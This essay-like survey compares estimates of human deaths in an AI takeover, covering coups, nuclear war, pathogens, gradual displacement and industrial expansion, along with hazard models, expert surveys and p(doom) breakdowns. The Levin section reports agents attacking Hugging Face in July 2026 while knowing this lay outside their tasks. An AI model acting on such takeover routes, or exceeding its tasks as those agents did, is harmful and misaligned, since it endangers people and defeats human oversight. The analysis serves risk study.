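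Greenblatt's guess for the takeover itself rests partly on the argument that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people, which he found moderately persuasive. Critics answered that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI would not need one. Greenblatt replied that a bloodless coup is often the best strategy even for rulers who live off mineral wealth and need few citizens. Another commenter pointed out that mass murder would bring sanctions and stop such rulers from selling their minerals, whereas an AI planning to take over the world would not need to trade with people. The comparison with coups is therefore weakest for an AI that already has its own industry.

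Another worry was that an AI might start a nuclear war, since that would hurt people more than machines, and that it would be more willing to take the risk if it feared a rival AI was about to act. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of people. He also asked how much more an AI would gain by killing 90% of people than by killing 30%.

One critic thought an AI could safely leave people alive only if it had become so powerful so fast that they posed no threat. If so, Greenblatt's 25% for the takeover itself is an average of very different probabilities for an AI with an overwhelming lead and one with a narrow lead.

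### Almost everyone or almost no one

The researcher John Clark Levin argued in 2026 that a takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone. He thinks that if people saw the AI's industry about to boil the oceans, they would fight back, and would either defeat the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. Industry could kill billions by accident only if the AI disempowered people almost instantly and without bloodshed. The AI would also have to care about people enough to choose that gentler method, but not enough to mind the deaths that followed.

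This argument is persuasive for an AI that is building factories while people still have armies. It is much less persuasive for an AI far stronger than everyone else, which could disarm people so easily that it would need to care about them only a little to do it gently. In a gradual takeover, people may have handed over their armies long before the heat becomes dangerous.

Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they collapse. A country's hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic, but once they are overwhelmed, deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He expects the same of humanity's power grids, factories and armed forces. This explains how deaths could jump from a few million to a few billion, but not why people who never relied on those defences would die. Those people would include most of the isolated communities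 that RAND expected to outlast a pandemic.

He then compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents. He says most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He thinks an AI would kill about half of humanity only if its abilities and intentions fell within a narrow range, just as a crash kills about half the passengers only within a narrow range of speeds and angles. The comparison suits a single event that strikes everyone at once, such as a rapid change in climate. Pathogens, however, have often killed only part of a population. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. Gradual displacement could also kill only part of humanity if some governments fed their people and others did not.

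Levin's last objection is that an AI might not calculate at all. When today's AI systems defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona. He imagines an AI running a physics experiment whose results upset its whole understanding of the world and drive it to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. His objection is a fair reason to doubt that the number of galaxies an AI would lose by sparing people decides whether it spares them. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 don't fit his description well, because they coordinated hundreds of participants and knew that the attack was outside their tasks. A deranged AI would also find it harder to take over.

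Levin gives the following figures for AI as a whole, without assuming that a takeover occurs:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept alive as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

He says that this comes to about 89% expected fatalities given a takeover. To get that number, suppose that half of humanity dies on average in the middle row and count only the first two rows as takeovers:

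(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) = 0.33 / 0.37 ≈ 89%.

None of the 63% can then be a takeover. But an AI might seize power and kill hardly anyone, and Greenblatt includes such cases. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers of this kind, expected fatalities would be

0.33 / 0.47 ≈ 70%,

and with 20 points they would be about 58%. Much of the gap between Levin's 89% and Greenblatt's 50% could therefore come from how often each of them expects a takeover that kills almost nobody, or from whether they would call it a takeover.

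Levin's argument about the shape of the outcomes need not change the average. Greenblatt expects 35% of people to die, on average, across the futures with survivors, but that doesn't mean he thinks 35% die in any one of them. The average would be about the same if nearly everyone died in about a third of those futures and almost no one died in the rest. Survivors would face a very different world if nearly everyone had died than if a third had.

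### How the time window changes the answer

Two forecasters could agree about every danger and still give different chances of extinction because they look different distances ahead. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, provide a simple way to show this. They let *m*(*t*) be the extinction hazard at time *t* after a takeover, which is roughly the chance that humanity dies out that year if it has survived until then. The chance that humanity is still alive at time *t* is

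*M*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*).

With a steady hazard *m*, the chance of surviving *t* years is exp(−*mt*). A hazard of 0.1% a year gives exp(−0.3) ≈ 74% after 300 years and exp(−1) ≈ 37% after 1,000. A one-off risk does not keep lowering the chance of survival, because people who survive it don't face it again.

The two economists also consider a hazard that mounts as the economy grows. In one version, it is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows at a steady rate *g* from a starting value of 1, the hazard rises by the same amount *εg* each year, where *ε* measures how dangerous growth is. Humanity's expected lifespan is then

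√(π / (2*εg*)).

If *g* is 25% and *ε* is 0.00004, values chosen here for illustration, the hazard starts at zero and rises over a century to 0.1% per year. The expected lifespan is then about 400 years.

| Chance that humanity is still alive | After 20 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off risk of 25% at the start | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Steady risk of 0.1% a year | 98% | 74% | 37% |
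| Risk that mounts to 0.1% after a century | 99.8% | 64% | 0.7% |

Over 20 years, the one-off risk is by far the most dangerous of these. Over 300 years, Greenblatt's limit, it is about as dangerous as the steady risk, and over 1,000 years it is the least dangerous.

A pathogen attack is close to a one-off risk, at least if the AI leaves any survivors alone. Gradual displacement is more like a steady or growing risk, so looking only at a short period makes it seem safer than it is. A slow decline in births, for example, would hardly register even after 300 years. But the risk could also fall over time. If the 0.1% annual risk halved every century, perhaps because the AIs' treatment of people became a settled custom, humanity would have about an 87% chance of surviving indefinitely.

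Some of the dangers Growiec and Prettner describe arise long after a takeover that seems to have gone well. An AI that looked after people according to an incomplete idea of what they need could provide food and air for centuries, then find a way to supply everything it recognises as valuable without something people need to live, such as fresh water. The chance of survival would drop suddenly from 100% to zero. An AI could also stop working, leaving people with factories they could not run or repair. Whether they survived would depend on how much of the older technology they could rebuild.

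However, the model sets the chance of survival to zero from the moment of takeover if the AI doesn't care about people. This leaves out cases where such an AI needs human workers for a decade or is offered something in return for sparing them. The model is useful for comparing time windows, but much less so for estimating how soon an indifferent AI would kill anyone.

### What surveys and p(doom) figures measure

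Most expert surveys combine death with disempowerment. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause either human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A researcher who thought a takeover would kill everyone and one who thought AIs would rule over a comfortable humanity could both have answered 10%, so the answers don't show what researchers expected to happen to people after a takeover.

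The wording of the question also affects the estimates. AI Impacts asked other researchers in the same survey about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability should not be higher than that of all the ways combined. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its questions. The estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% in response to a slightly altered version of the question.

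The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected separate forecasts for mass death and extinction. The median domain expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by then. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Extinction was about a quarter as likely as the wider catastrophe for the experts and less than a fifth as likely for the superforecasters. These ratios are close to Greenblatt's 25% but support it only weakly, because the tournament's catastrophes include disasters without a takeover and exclude takeovers that kill few people.

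The figures that people call "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, have the same problem as the surveys. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano's as 46%. That is his chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and it includes a permanent dystopia in which nobody need die. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks down his view. He gives a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one. Most people therefore die in

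11 / 22 = 50%

of takeovers. The other deaths he considers, with a probability of 9%, come from causes such as more destructive wars.

Even this 50% depends on the time window, because Christiano counts only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. Of the 22%, 15 points are takeovers by AI systems that people build, and 7 are later takeovers by smarter systems that those AIs build. If the later takeovers all came after the ten years, the whole 11% would come from the first group, and most people would die in 11/15, or about 73%, of the takeovers in that group.

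Growiec and Prettner show why nobody can work backwards from p(doom) to the chance of surviving a takeover. In their model, *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, *p*₂ that it then takes over, *p*₃ that it is misaligned, and *p*₄ that an AI which starts out aligned cannot correct its goals later. Then

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂[*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃)*p*₄],

and the part in square brackets is the chance of doom given a takeover. They know of no expert estimates of the four parts, so they make up sets of values that roughly match well-known totals:

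| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | p(doom) | Doom given a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 75% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 65% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 19% |

The totals are similar, but the probability of doom given a takeover ranges from 19% to 75%. Here, too, doom includes permanent disempowerment, so the chance of extinction could be lower in every row.

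### Estimates for particular routes

None of these estimates gives a separate chance of survival for each route, but in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano ranks the reasons people might die. He puts conflict between powerful AI systems first, then killing by AIs too weak to be secure, then AIs with particular preferences about Earth or people, and indifference last. His ranking suggests that conflict between AIs causes more deaths than any other route, but he gives no numbers. A route can rank first because it is more common, even if it is no deadlier than the others.

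A participant in the online discussion *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* put the chance that AIs suddenly take over without people's consent and quickly kill everyone below 10%. They gave a higher but unspecified chance to extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), by a co-author of the work on gradual disempowerment, describes a sudden and a gradual route to people losing all power and dying out. It suggests that this outcome could be more likely than not, but doesn't give a separate probability for each route.

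Greenblatt's method could produce a separate estimate for each route if someone supplied the inputs. One of his reasons that slight caring might fail is the industrial race, which disappears if a single AI holds power. Suppose, using invented percentages, that slight caring fails 10% of the time under a single AI and 60% of the time among rivals that cannot agree to slow down. With his 85% for slight caring, people would survive industrial expansion in 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 77% of takeovers by a single AI and 0.85 × 0.40 = 34% of takeovers by rivals.

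The overall estimate therefore depends on how likely each route is, as well as on how deadly it is. Every number in the next table is invented, and the two mixes represent forecasters who agree about the danger of each route but disagree about which one AI will take:

| Route | Chance of extinction | Expected fatalities | Weight in mix A | Weight in mix B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One far stronger AI | 25% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
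| Strike by an AI with a narrow advantage | 10% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Displacement in which people lose the means to live | 15% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Displacement in which property rights survive | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Several rival AIs | 40% | 60% | 10% | 10% |

Weighting each route's figures and adding them up gives a 22% chance of extinction and 35% expected fatalities for mix A. For mix B, the chance of extinction is lower, at 15%, but expected fatalities are higher, at 48%. A forecaster who published only the chance of extinction would make mix B look safer, although it would kill about a billion more people on average.
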